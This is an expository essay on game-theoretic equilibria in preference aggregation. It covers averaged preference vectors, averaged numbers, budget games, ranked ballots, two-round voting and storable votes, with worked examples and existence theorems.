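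The cycle also doesn't predict what real groups would do. Manea (2016), in the MIT lecture slides *Game Theory*, describes processes of this kind as myopic. Players who care about later rounds would realize that their present reports affect what the others do next. More generally, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no adjustment process that meets a minimal set of requirements leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

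### The exact threshold

Feffer and colleagues make a small error in their published theorem. They state that a pure-strategy equilibrium requires φ to be strictly less than 180° − δ, but by their own definition of equilibrium, one also exists when φ equals 180° − δ.

For α = 0.4 the threshold is 138.2°. If the majority reports −41.8°, its report is opposite to the minority's true vector. The minority can then move the aggregate vector to 0° by reporting 90°, or to −83.6° by reporting −173.6°. Both directions are 138.2° from its true vector, so both reports are best responses. Only the 90° report leaves the aggregate vector at the majority's ideal, and the paper's proof that there is no equilibrium relies on the possibility that the minority chooses the other. But an equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing their report. The pair −41.8° and 90° qualifies because the majority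 already has its ideal and the minority is indifferent between its two best responses.

A general result in Manea's slides confirms this. If the set of possible reports is closed and bounded, and payoffs vary continuously with the reports and with some feature of the game, then a limit of pure-strategy equilibria is itself a pure-strategy equilibrium. Here the feature is the opposition angle, and there is a pure-strategy equilibrium at every angle just below 138.2°, so there must also be one at 138.2°.

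The correction matters little in practice, because no real pair of groups will fall exactly on the boundary, and an equilibrium that depends on an indifferent minority is fragile. It matters when writing a program to test for equilibria, because checking for strict gains and checking for ties produce different results at the boundary.

### Ruling out an equilibrium in other games

The averaging argument contains a test that also works for other rules. A player's guarantee is the highest payoff they can get if the others choose the reports that are worst for them and they see those reports before choosing their own. At a pure-strategy equilibrium, every player is making the best reply to the others' actual reports, so every player gets at least their guarantee. If no outcome gives all players at least their guarantees, the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium.

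In matching pennies, a player who sees the other coin can always win a penny, so each player has a guarantee of +1, but no cell of the table gives +1 to both. In the averaging game, the majority's guarantee is agreement on 100 percent of choices. The worst majority report for the minority is directly opposite the minority's true vector, and the minority can still turn the aggregate vector by δ from there. The minority's guarantee is therefore δ/180°, or 23 percent of choices when α = 0.4. If the machine agrees with the majority on every choice, it agrees with the minority on a share 1 − φ/180°. This share meets the minority's guarantee only when φ is at most 180° − δ, the same threshold as before.

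Without a fixed length for reports, either group could outweigh the other's report and get exactly its own ideal. Both guarantees would be 100 percent, so two groups that disagreed about anything would have no pure-strategy equilibrium. Fixing the length makes an equilibrium possible by weakening the minority.

Passing the test does not prove that an equilibrium exists, however, because an outcome may give every player enough even when no set of reports is an equilibrium. To prove that one exists, the analyst has to find it, as with the reports −41.8° and 90°, or rely on a general theorem.

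### Theorems that guarantee an equilibrium

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomize. He said that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself, which makes it a fixed point of the map from each combination to the set of combinations that counter it. Nash used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such a point exists.

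Nash's theorem would guarantee an equilibrium for a survey with a finite set of possible answers. But that equilibrium may require respondents to randomize their answers, as players do in matching pennies, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a pure-strategy equilibrium exists.

For games with a continuous range of options there is a theorem about pure strategies. Manea proves it with the same fixed-point argument, and MIT's *14.122 Problem Set #3* sets it as an exercise under the names of Gérard Debreu, Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg. A pure-strategy equilibrium exists if three conditions hold:

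- Each player's set of strategies is convex and compact. Convex means that any point on the straight line between two allowed strategies is also allowed. Compact means, for sets like these, that the set is bounded and includes its own edges.
- Payoffs are continuous, so that a tiny change in anyone's strategy never makes a payoff jump.
- Each player's payoff is quasi-concave in their own strategy. If x and y are two strategies and z lies on the line between them, then z is never worse for the player than the worse of x and y.

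Quasi-concavity ensures that a player's best replies form one connected piece. If two strategies are both best replies, so is every strategy on the line between them.

A standard example that meets all three conditions is a market with two firms. Each chooses an output between 0 and 1, the price is 1 minus the total output, and production costs nothing. A firm that produces q₁ while its rival produces q₂ earns q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂). As q₁ grows, this profit rises to a single peak and then falls, so it is quasi-concave. The best reply to q₂ is (1 − q₂)/2, so each firm is making its best reply when both produce one third. The conditions also hold when a group averages single numbers on a scale, such as committee members' scores.

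Averaging preference vectors of length one does not satisfy the convexity condition. Payoffs are continuous, because the aggregate vector is never shorter than 1 − 2α and so always has a definite direction. The set of reports is compact, but it is a circle, which is not convex. For example, the point halfway between reports at 0° and 90° has a length of only 0.71, so the rules don't allow it as a report. A hole like this can be enough to remove a fixed point. Rotating a filled disc by 10° leaves only its center in place, so the same rotation of a circle has no fixed point.

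Letting groups report any vector of length one or less, so that they can express weaker preferences, may not restore the equilibrium. The set of possible reports changes from a circle to a disc, which is convex, but payoffs are no longer continuous everywhere. If the majority of 60 percent reports a vector of length two thirds and the minority reports a full-length vector in the opposite direction, the two cancel out, and a tiny change in the reports can point the aggregate vector in any direction.

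The other problem is that the minority's payoff isn't quasi-concave. Let φ = 170° and let the majority report −10°, directly opposite the minority's true vector. The minority has two best replies, at 121.8° and −141.8°, which turn the aggregate vector by the full 41.8° in opposite directions. With either reply, the machine agrees with the minority on 23 percent of choices. The average of these replies points at 170°, along the minority's true vector, with a length of two thirds. It doesn't turn the aggregate vector at all, so the machine disagrees with the minority about everything, and no report is worse for the minority.

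Allowing shorter reports does not change the threshold of 180° − δ. A majority that shortens its report only lets the minority turn the aggregate vector further, which makes the equilibrium condition harder to meet. The minority gains nothing by shortening its report, since it needs the full length to reach its turning limit. Above the threshold there is still no pure-strategy equilibrium. At or below it, the original equilibrium remains, although there may now be others that produce the same aggregate vector.

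The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a pure-strategy equilibrium. The circle is non-convex whether the groups are 120° or 170° apart, yet an equilibrium exists at 120°. Many elections also have pure-strategy equilibria, even though ballots are discrete. So if a rule breaks one of the conditions, the theorem doesn't apply, and an analyst has to work out the best replies to determine whether an equilibrium exists.

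If players may randomize, an equilibrium is guaranteed under much weaker conditions. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that a game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium whenever the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. The strategy sets need not be convex, because players can randomize between reports instead of averaging them. In the original game, where reports must have length one, the midpoint of the reports at 0° and 90° is too short to be allowed. But a group can toss a coin to choose between the two reports, and its expected payoff is then the average of the two payoffs. The game meets both of Glicksberg's conditions, so it has a mixed-strategy equilibrium at every opposition angle, including those above the threshold.

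## Testing other rules: averaged numbers, shared budgets and ranked ballots

A rule that averages preference vectors has no pure-strategy equilibrium when groups are nearly opposed, but many other manipulable rules do have one. Whether one exists depends on what people report, the limits on their reports, and the shape of their preferences.

### Averaging single numbers

Suppose the majority and the minority must choose one number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a transport budget that goes to cycling. Each group reports a number in that range, and the result is the average of the reports, weighted by group size. Each group has single-peaked preferences, meaning that it has an ideal number and, of two results on the same side of that ideal, prefers the nearer one. This game meets the three conditions of the existence theorem for continuous games, so it has a pure-strategy equilibrium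 no matter how far apart the groups' ideals are.

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, describe that equilibrium for any number of players. Let b be a player's ideal, w the player's weight, and S everyone else's contribution, which is the sum of their reports multiplied by their weights. The player can put the result anywhere from S to S + w. The best response is therefore to report

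- 0 if S is above b,
- (b − S)/w if b lies between S and S + w, which makes the result exactly b,
- 1 if b is above S + w.

Suppose a majority with weight 0.6 wants 0.2 and a minority with weight 0.4 wants 0.9. Truthful reports give a weighted average of 0.48. The minority wants a higher result, so it reports 1, which contributes 0.4. That alone is above the majority's ideal, so the majority reports 0 and the result is 0.4. Neither can do better, because the majority can't report less than 0 and the minority can't report more than 1. The table adds two other pairs of ideals, calculated with the same rule.

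| Majority's ideal | Minority's ideal | Result if truthful | Majority's equilibrium report | Minority's equilibrium report | Equilibrium result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row the minority gets exactly what it wants. That can't happen at a pure-strategy equilibrium of the vector game, where the machine always follows the majority.

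The minority keeps its influence here because the scale has ends. To hold the result at its ideal of 0.2 while the minority reports 1, the majority would have to report −1/3, which is off the scale. If the scale ran from −1 to 2, the minority would report 2, the majority would report −1, and the result would be 0.2. If the scale had no ends, two groups with different ideals would have no pure-strategy equilibrium, just as with vectors of unlimited length. Whoever picks the ends of a rating scale therefore also decides how much influence a minority has, perhaps without realizing it.

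The equilibrium result is unique. It is the median of the n players' ideals and n − 1 running totals of their weights. The totals start with the weight of the player with the highest ideal, add the other players' weights in descending order of ideal, and stop before the last player. In the first row of the table, the ideals are 0.9 and 0.2, the only running total is the minority's weight of 0.4, and the median of the three is 0.4.

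Rollmann's *Voting over Resource Allocation* describes a volleyball team whose three members want to spend 25, 40 and 65 of their 100 euros on balls. The median of these three amounts and the two running totals, 33.3 and 66.7, is 40. The members reach that average by reporting 0, 20 and 100, which gives the middle member exactly what they want. Typically, anyone whose ideal is above the result reports the maximum, and anyone whose ideal is below it reports the minimum.

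The outcome is also the same whether people act as groups or alone. If 600 majority members and 400 minority members report separately, the formula again gives 0.4. Renault and Trannoy note that every equilibrium of this game is a strong equilibrium, meaning that no group of players can all gain by changing their reports together. By contrast, with averaged vectors, a minority that can't coordinate may get stuck in an outcome it could improve by acting together.

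### How far strategic reports move the average

In a large population, almost everyone reports 0 or 1. The result y is then the share of the total weight that belongs to people who want more than y. Renault and Trannoy derive from this that if the average of the true ideals is μ, the strategic result lies between 1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ. For an average ideal of 0.5, the result lies between 0.29 and 0.71, so strategic reporting can shift it by at most 0.21.

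The paper mistakenly gives 0.21 as the largest possible shift for any population, when its own formula allows 0.25. Suppose half the people want 0.5 and the other half want 0, so the average ideal is 0.25. The first half all report 1 and the second half all report 0, which gives a result of 0.5, a shift of 0.25. This happens because people with moderate ideals can exaggerate, but people who already want 0 can't go any lower. The largest shift occurs when the average ideal is 0.25 or 0.75.

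To judge whether a shift of up to a quarter of the scale is tolerable, we can compare the strategic average with the weighted median of the ideals, which is what a majority vote would produce. When the average ideal is 0.5, the median can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If 51 percent of people want 0 and the rest want 1, the median is 0, whereas the strategic average is 0.49. But the median is sometimes closer to the average ideal. In an example from Renault and Trannoy, 60 percent of people have ideals spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the other 40 percent want exactly 0.4. The average ideal is 0.28, the median is 0.33, and the strategic average is 0.4.

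Some tax systems work like this game. French firms paid a training tax of 0.5 percent of their payroll and chose which schools and training programs received their money. The tax raised 2 billion euros in 2011. Each school's share of the total was a weighted average of the firms' choices. Renault and Trannoy report that firms, especially small ones, typically gave everything to one institution, although they could have divided it. This fits the prediction of extreme reports, but a small firm may have given to one school because it dealt with only one.

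### The link to median rules

The formula for the equilibrium result closely resembles the generalized median rules, a family of strategyproof rules that take the median of everyone's reported ideals and some numbers fixed in advance. If n people have equal weights, averaging their strategic reports gives the same result as taking the median of their true ideals and the fixed numbers 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n.

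Yamamura and Kawasaki showed that this holds for a wider class of average rules and that people who keep adjusting their reports learn to play the equilibrium. *On Coalitional Stability and Single-peakedness* (Yamamura, 2011) summarizes their argument for preferring the average in some cases. An average rule has a single equilibrium result, but a median rule has many, some of them bad for everyone. For instance, if all three volleyball players report 0 for balls, the median is 0 and no single player can change it, even though all three would be better off if they all told the truth. This can't be an equilibrium under the average rule, because any one of them could raise the result.

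This argument depends on which equilibrium people will reach. Under the median rule, no one can gain by misreporting, so the bad equilibria require people to misreport anyway. A designer who thinks that unlikely has little reason to prefer the average to the median.

Yamamura adds a general test for rules that produce a single number, provided that anyone who can move the result from one number to another can also choose any number in between. The test splits the people into one side that pushes the result as low as possible and another that pushes it as high as possible. A strong equilibrium exists for all single-peaked preferences only if, for every such split, the result is the same whichever side moves first. Averaging passes, since one side reports 0 and the other reports 1 in either order. Matching pennies fails because whoever moves second wins. Yamamura also proves that any strong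 equilibrium gives the same result as some median rule of this kind, although the fixed numbers may depend on who is on which side.

### Dividing a budget

A budget for two projects is a single number, since the first project's share determines the second's. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (Becker, Fries and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show what happens when preferences are not single-peaked. Two people each control half the money. One wants the total split as evenly as possible, and the other wants it concentrated on one project, no matter which.

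If the total is uneven, the first person, who wants balance, can move some money to the smaller project. If it is even, the second, who wants concentration, can put their whole half into one project and make it uneven. One of them always wants to change, so there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, as in matching pennies. This happens because their goals conflict. If both wanted concentration, they could put everything into the same project and neither would want to change.

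With three or more projects, the possible reports form a triangle or a higher-dimensional version of one. This shape has no hole, unlike the set of vectors of length one, whose hole can prevent a pure-strategy equilibrium. Such an equilibrium therefore always exists if payoffs are continuous and no one finds a mixture of two budgets worse than both of them.

Many studies measure a person's dissatisfaction by adding up the differences, project by project, between the actual budget and their ideal one. For such preferences, Becker and colleagues prove that a set of reports is an equilibrium exactly when nobody gives money to a project that ends up with more than they want it to have.

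Reports again tend toward extremes. Rollmann proves that if three projects share the budget and everyone has a different ideal, at most one person gives something to every project in equilibrium. Suppose that three people have the ideal budgets (90, 5, 5), (30, 40, 30) and (30, 30, 40), in percent. The average of their ideals is (50, 25, 25), but in the only equilibrium each person puts everything into their favorite project, so each project gets a third. The first person has by far the strongest preference for one project, but the result doesn't reflect this because all three people give their favorite the maximum.

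Other ideals allow several equilibria. This example is also Rollmann's:

| | Ideal budget | Report in equilibrium 1 | Report in equilibrium 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | (30, 10, 60) | (10, 0, 90) | (90, 0, 10) |
| Person 2 | (10, 30, 60) | (0, 10, 90) | (0, 90, 10) |
| Person 3 | (20, 20, 60) | (50, 50, 0) | (0, 0, 100) |
| Resulting budget | | (20, 20, 60) | (30, 30, 40) |

All three people are worse off in equilibrium 2. Persons 1 and 2 are each 40 points from their ideal instead of 20, and person 3 is 40 points away instead of 0. They all want the third project to get 60 percent, yet it gets only 40. Person 1 could move money from the first project to the third, but would lose as much on the first as they gained on the third.

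If persons 1 and 2 moved money together, each would benefit from the other's change. For instance, reporting (60, 0, 40) and (0, 60, 40) would produce the better budget of (20, 20, 60). So with three projects, unlike with a single number, it can matter whether people can coordinate.

The bad equilibrium also depends on how people measure distance. If person 1 cared about the straight-line distance between budgets, they would gain by moving money to the third project even if nobody else did, and equilibrium 2 would disappear. In a straight line, a budget of (20, 30, 50) is 24.5 points from person 1's ideal, compared with 28.3 for (30, 30, 40). Anyone using this model to predict an inefficient result should check that people trade one project off against another point for point.

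### Computing a budget equilibrium

Becker and colleagues want to compute an equilibrium and advise each person how to allocate their share, so that citizens don't have to find one themselves. No known method finds an equilibrium quickly for games in general, but they give a short procedure for budget games with the preferences just described. It takes the projects one at a time, going through the people from the one who wants the most for that project to the one who wants the least. Each person adds money until the project reaches the level they want or their share runs out. Nobody pays into a project that ends up above their ideal, so the result is an equilibrium.

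The procedure can take the projects in any order, but the order can determine which equilibrium it finds. In Rollmann's example, starting with the first project and then the second uses up most of persons 1 and 2's money, and the final budget is (30, 30, 40). Starting with the third project, and letting persons 1 and 2 pay before person 3 when all want the same amount, leads to (20, 20, 60), which is better for everyone. A city that used this procedure to advise its citizens would need to compare several equilibria first. Otherwise it could recommend a bad budget even though no citizen could do better by changing only their own contributions.

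Becker and colleagues also cover other kinds of preferences. If each euro in a project is worth a fixed amount to a person, they give everything to a project they value most. If people need projects in fixed proportions, such as buses and bus lanes, every equilibrium produces the same total budget, which maximizes the product of everyone's satisfaction. Becker and colleagues prove that a computer can find this budget in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, which had been an open question. Most of these methods also work when people control unequal shares, but they may take much longer if the shares are awkward fractions.

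In every equilibrium of a budget game, each person does at least as well as they could guarantee by choosing in advance how to spend their own share. For example, a minority with 40 percent of the money can ensure that its favorite project gets 40 percent. When a machine acts only on the direction of an averaged vector, minorities have no comparable safeguard.

### Ranked ballots: too many equilibria or none

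Plurality voting has the opposite problem from vector averaging, since it allows absurd equilibria such as a unanimous vote for the candidate everyone likes least. Any result with a lead of three or more votes is an equilibrium, whoever wins, because one voter can reduce the lead by at most two by switching. So even if we know that such a game has a pure-strategy equilibrium, we can infer almost nothing about who will win.

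Researchers have tried to remove the absurd equilibria by assuming that voters behave more sensibly, for example by misreporting only when they have a clear reason. Elkind and colleagues studied games between voters who could each gain by being the only one to misreport. These voters choose only between the truth and lies of that kind, so a unanimous vote for a hated candidate is impossible. Grandi, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Gibbard–Satterthwaite Games for k-Approval Voting Rules*, also include voters who lie only to counter someone else's lie. They prove that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists under plurality even with such voters.

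A pure-strategy equilibrium may not exist when each voter names two candidates. In an example from Grandi and colleagues, with the candidates renamed, two voters choose among six candidates. The candidate named most often wins, and ties go to whoever comes first alphabetically. Voter 1 ranks the candidates E, F, B, A, D, C, and voter 2 ranks them C, D, F, A, E, B. Each voter can cast either a truthful ballot, which names their top two, or one untruthful ballot.

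| Voter 1 names | Voter 2 names | Winner | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F (truthful) | C and D (truthful) | C | Voter 1, by naming B and E |
| B and E | C and D (truthful) | B | Voter 2, by naming A and F |
| B and E | A and F | A | Voter 1, by returning to the truth |
| E and F (truthful) | A and F | F | Voter 2, by returning to the truth |

These are the only four combinations, and in each one a voter would do better by changing their ballot, so there is no pure-strategy equilibrium. Voter 1 lies to stop C, voter 2 lies to stop B, and each lie gives the other voter a reason to switch ballots.

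The result depends heavily on which lies the voters may use. If they could name any two candidates, there would be an equilibrium in which voter 1 names A and B, voter 2 names A and C, and A wins. An equilibrium would also exist if voter 2's untruthful ballot were A and C instead of A and F. Voter 2 only needs A to win, and adding F later gives voter 1 a reason to switch back.

Grandi and colleagues study which limits on how voters lie guarantee an equilibrium when the only players are voters who could gain by being the only one to lie. If voters name two candidates, an equilibrium exists as long as each player who lies to promote a candidate has a lie available that doesn't also promote someone they like less. If voters name three, it is enough that players change their ballots as little as possible. If they name four, even this may not be enough. In one example with six voters and eight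 candidates, three voters can each either vote honestly or tell one minimal lie, and in each of the eight combinations at least one of them wants to change their ballot.

### Voters who prefer the truth or would rather stay home

Another way to remove absurd equilibria is to assume that voters who can't affect the result prefer to vote truthfully (truth-biased voters) or to abstain (lazy voters). Either preference can also remove every pure-strategy equilibrium.

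In the following example, worked out from the definition of truth bias, six voters use plurality to choose among A, B, C and D, with ties going to the earlier letter. Two voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. The fifth voter ranks them C, B, A, D, and the sixth ranks them D, A, B, C.

If everyone is truthful, A and B tie with two votes each, and A wins. The fifth voter can make B win by switching from C to B. The sixth voter can then switch from D to A and make A win again. Now the fifth voter's lie achieves nothing, so they go back to C. That makes the sixth voter's lie unnecessary, so they go back to D, and the cycle starts again. No other combination of votes is stable, because a truth-biased voter lies only if the lie makes a difference. Without the truth bias, the cycle would stop when both voters were lying.

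For lazy voters, there is a complete list of the cases in which an equilibrium exists if chance settles ties. Elkind, Markakis and colleagues (2016), in *Complexity of Finding Equilibria of Plurality Voting Under Structured Preferences*, set out three:

- All voters have the same favorite, in which case one of them votes and the rest stay home.
- Every voter has a different favorite.
- The voters divide into equal groups of at least two people, each group backing a different candidate from the same short list.

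In the last two cases, every voter must also like the lottery among the tied candidates at least as much as a certain win for their second choice among them.

These conditions are very restrictive. A committee of seven can't divide into equal groups of two or more people, so if it has fewer than seven candidates, it has no pure-strategy equilibrium unless all its members share a favorite. Members of real committees who expect a close vote probably turn up without calculating whether their own vote will matter, so this result doesn't imply that real committees are unstable.

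For larger electorates, finding out whether an equilibrium exists can be very difficult. Elkind and colleagues combine the two kinds of voters with three ways of breaking ties: a fixed order, a random draw among the tied candidates, and the choice of a randomly drawn voter. In every combination except lazy voters with a fixed order, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard, which means that probably no method is fast for every election.

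The hard cases use intricate sets of preferences. Elkind and colleagues show that if preferences follow a single dimension, the problem becomes manageable in almost all the combinations, under a mild assumption about how voters feel about ties. In one version, candidates lie on a line from left to right and voters prefer those nearer their favorite. Small elections are also manageable. Seven voters who can each choose one of four candidates or abstain have only 78,125 combinations of votes, so a computer can check them all.

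It can also be computationally hard for voters to tell whether a lie is safe, meaning that it is always at least as good as the truth. In the games between manipulators, Elkind and colleagues found that this is easy to test under plurality but hard when ballots name four candidates. They suggest that such complexity may discourage manipulation, although people who don't calculate can still misreport on a hunch.

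### When voters have private information

Equilibria can also be hard to find when voters have only private clues about which option suits them. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a community voting on whether to accept restrictions during an epidemic. Everyone wants the restrictions if the risk is high and opposes them if it is low. If the risk is high, 90 percent of the voters' clues point to high risk, but if it is low, 60 percent still do.

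Voting according to one's clue isn't an equilibrium. Suppose 11 voters start out thinking that high and low risk are equally likely. A single vote matters only if the other ten split five to five. If the others follow their clues, such a split is about 135 times as likely when the risk is low as when it is high. Given such a split, even a voter whose own clue points to high risk should think that low risk is about 90 times as likely as high risk, and vote to reject.

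Each voter has only four strategies that don't involve chance: follow the clue, do the opposite, always accept, or always reject. If everyone uses the same one, a large community almost always makes the same decision whether the risk is high or low, because most clues point to high risk in both cases. The community would do much better if a third of the voters always rejected and the rest followed their clues, since about 60 percent would then accept when the risk is high and 40 percent when it is low. But identical voters can't tell which of them belong to that third.

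Han and colleagues prove that, in a large class of games like this, majority voting in one round has no symmetric pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which voters with the same preferences use the same strategy. The result makes sense only for equilibria in which no group of voters can gain by deviating together, which is the kind the paper mainly studies. If only individuals can deviate, always rejecting is an equilibrium, just as a unanimous vote for a hated candidate is, because no single voter can change the outcome.

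The proposed remedy is to hold a poll before the vote. In the poll, voters whose preference depends on the risk report their clues, and everyone sees the totals. People then vote for the option they now think best, and only this vote counts. In the epidemic example, a large community would accept the restrictions if more than about 77 percent of the clues in the poll pointed to high risk.

Han and colleagues show that this behavior is approximately an equilibrium, even when groups can deviate together, and that any gain from deviating shrinks to zero as the number of voters grows. It still works if some voters always want to accept and others always want to reject, as long as neither kind makes up more than half the electorate and everyone knows each kind's share. In simulations with AI agents as voters and biased clues, agents using a reasoning model reached the right decision more often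 with two rounds than with one.

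## Finding the mixed-strategy equilibrium and reading what it says

When the two groups are nearly opposed, the averaging game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. By Glicksberg's theorem, it does have a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which the groups may randomize their reports. Feffer and colleagues consider only pure strategies and do not solve for it. In the solution below, derived from their model, the majority always makes the same report, while the minority chooses at random between two. The minority then wins some disputed cases, which it never does at a pure-strategy equilibrium.

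### The solution with cosine payoffs

Suppose each group's payoff is the cosine of the angle between the aggregate vector and the group's true vector, as in the paper's proofs. Let ε = 180° − φ, which measures how far the groups are from complete opposition. The majority's true vector points at 0°, so the direction exactly opposite the minority's true vector is −ε, and that is what the majority reports. The minority can then turn the aggregate vector by the full turning limit δ either way, to δ − ε or to −(δ + ε). It chooses δ − ε, which is nearer the majority's ideal, with probability

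p = sin(δ + ε) / (2 sin δ cos ε),

and otherwise turns the aggregate vector the other way.

For α = 0.4 and φ = 170°, the majority reports −10°. The minority reports 121.8° with probability 0.60, which puts the aggregate vector at 31.8°, and −141.8° with probability 0.40, which puts it at −51.8°.

Because the majority's report is directly opposite the minority's true vector, these are the minority's two best responses, and they are equally good. Any mixture of them is therefore also a best response, so the minority's own payoffs do not determine p.

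The majority's payoffs do. When the majority moves its report by a small angle, both possible aggregate vectors move by almost exactly the same angle, because each is already turned as far as it will go. One gets closer to 0° and the other gets further away. The cosine changes at a rate equal to the sine of the angle, so the expected gain and loss balance when

p sin(δ − ε) = (1 − p) sin(δ + ε).

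Solving this for p gives the formula above. In the example, the majority's expected cosine is 0.757, compared with 0.754 if it reported truthfully and 0.753 if it reported −20°.

The balance alone doesn't prove that −ε is the majority's best report, since it would also hold at a worst one. The minority's two reports turn the aggregate vector as far as possible only if the majority reports exactly −ε. If the majority moves away from −ε, the two possible aggregate vectors get closer together, which benefits the majority. For −ε to be better than nearby reports, this benefit must be small enough that cos 2δ + sin² ε > 0. When the groups are completely opposed, this requires α to be below √2 − 1, or about 0.414. A 45 percent minority meets the condition only up to an opposition angle of about 144°. Beyond that angle, a mixed-strategy equilibrium still exists, but it has a different form.

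A 40 percent minority meets the condition at every angle, and in numerical checks at 150°, 170° and 180°, no report further away was better for the majority. The minority's expected share of disputed cases is (δ − pε)/φ. The table compares this with the share the minority would win if both groups reported truthfully.

| Opposition angle φ | Majority's report | Aggregate vector (probability) | Disputed cases the minority wins at equilibrium | Disputed cases it wins if both are truthful |
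|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150° | −30° | 11.8° (82%) or −71.8° (18%) | 11% | 26% |
| 160° | −20° | 21.8° (70%) or −61.8° (30%) | 17% | 20% |
| 170° | −10° | 31.8° (60%) or −51.8° (40%) | 21% | 11% |
| 180° | 0° | 41.8° (50%) or −41.8° (50%) | 23% | 0% |

At the threshold of 138.2°, p reaches 1, so the minority stops randomizing and the solution becomes the pure-strategy equilibrium in which the minority wins nothing. As the opposition angle grows from there, the minority's equilibrium share rises and its share under honest reporting falls. The two shares are equal at about 162°, so the minority does better when everyone is strategic only if the angle is larger than that.

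Smaller minorities gain less. At complete opposition, the equilibrium share is δ/180°, which is about 14 percent of disputes for a 30 percent minority, 8 percent for a 20 percent minority and 3.5 percent for a 10 percent minority. The game is zero-sum at that angle, so each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. At smaller angles, there may be other mixed-strategy equilibria with different payoffs.

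### If the groups count decisions instead

Feffer and colleagues treat the cosine and the share of decisions won as equivalent payoffs, but the two can rank gambles differently. Once players randomize, the model in Osborne and Rubinstein's lecture notes *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (2005) includes players' rankings of gambles.

The solution above is not an equilibrium when each group's payoff is the share of decisions it wins. Suppose the groups are completely opposed and α = 0.4. Under that solution the majority reports 0°, and the aggregate vector ends up 41.8° to one side or the other, so the majority loses 23.2 percent of decisions either way. If the majority reported 29.8° instead, the aggregate vector would be equally likely to end up at 0° or 66.9°. Its average distance from the majority's ideal would be 33.5°, and the majority would expect to lose only 18.6 percent of decisions.

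A majority that counts decisions would therefore change its report, but one with cosine payoffs would not, because changing would lower its expected payoff from 0.745 to 0.696. The cosine falls slowly at small angles and faster at larger ones, so the bad outcome at 66.9° lowers the expected payoff more than the good outcome at 0° raises it.

These numbers also limit what the minority can win at complete opposition if both groups count decisions. The minority can guarantee itself an expected 18.6 percent by tossing a fair coin between its two reports, since ±29.8° are the majority's best answers to that coin. The majority can hold the minority to 23.2 percent by reporting truthfully. The minority's equilibrium share is between these two figures. The majority also has to randomize, because any definite report other than 0° would give the minority a single best answer, and if the majority reported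 0°, it would want to change its report.

So the exact probabilities depend on which payoff we use, a modeling choice that the paper treats as harmless. But with any of these payoffs, a 40 percent minority that disagrees with the majority about everything wins roughly a fifth of disputes.

### The minority needs a single coin

The solution treats the minority as one player that makes one random choice. Suppose instead that each minority member tosses a separate coin to choose between 131.8° and −131.8°, in a population of 1,000 with a minority of 400 and completely opposed groups. About half would choose each angle, so the sideways parts of their reports would nearly cancel, and the aggregate vector would typically end up within 3° of the majority's ideal. The minority's expected share of disputes would fall from 23 percent to about 1 percent. With 400,000 minority members, it would be practically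 zero.

All 400 members therefore have to follow the same coin toss, and the majority must not learn the result before it reports, or it can cancel the pull and win every dispute. A party or union that reports on its members' behalf could keep the result secret, but a minority that has to announce its plan publicly to reach its members could not. The majority needs much less organization, since its equilibrium report is the truth when the two groups are completely opposed. Feffer and colleagues' informal argument that members of a group need not collude therefore doesn't carry over to this equilibrium.

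### Storable votes and the Colonel Blotto game

The best evidence that unpredictability can protect a minority comes from a different rule, storable votes. Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017), in *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, studied committees in which a majority supports every proposal and a minority opposes every one. With one vote per person on each proposal, the minority always loses. Under storable votes, each person gets as many votes as there are proposals and may distribute them freely among the proposals. The side with more votes on a proposal wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

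This creates a version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields and whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it. If the majority spreads its votes evenly, the minority can win some proposals by concentrating its votes on them. But if the majority knows which proposals the minority has picked, it can win those too, so the minority has to choose unpredictably.

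In the classic game, one commander controls each army, but in a committee without communication, each voter acts alone. Casella and colleagues prove that when the majority is large enough, independent voters can't reproduce the known equilibria of the classic game. Those equilibria require the total votes on a proposal to be spread evenly over a range of numbers, and the sum of many independent choices generally isn't spread that way. If the members of each group can talk privately, they can randomize as a group and reproduce these equilibria.

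Randomizing independently is still useful under this rule because a vote on one proposal does not cancel a vote on another. It is useless when a machine averages vectors, since opposite reports cancel in the average. In one equilibrium with four proposals, each of three majority members casts one vote on every proposal, and each of two minority members casts two votes on each of two proposals chosen at random. If both minority members pick the same proposal, it gets four votes against the majority's three. Each proposal has a 1/4 chance of being picked by both, so the minority wins a quarter of the proposals on average.

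Casella and colleagues also prove two more general results. If the majority outnumbers the minority by less than the number of proposals, the minority can expect to win something in every equilibrium. Even outside equilibrium, minority voters have a positive chance of winning, whatever the majority does, if each concentrates their votes enough and treats all proposals alike when choosing at random. This second result requires that the majority be no larger than the size of the minority times the number of proposals. For example, suppose a committee of ten majority members and seven minority members votes on four proposals. If each minority member puts all their votes on one random proposal, the minority would win about 20 percent of proposals even against the majority's best coordinated response.

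Committees without communication can also have pure-strategy equilibria if they are large enough. In these equilibria, the two groups vote on different proposals, and no single voter can change any result. With five majority members, four minority members and three proposals, there is an equilibrium in which the minority wins two of the three. Casella and colleagues doubt that people would reach such equilibria, because that would take a lot of coordination, including between the opposing groups.

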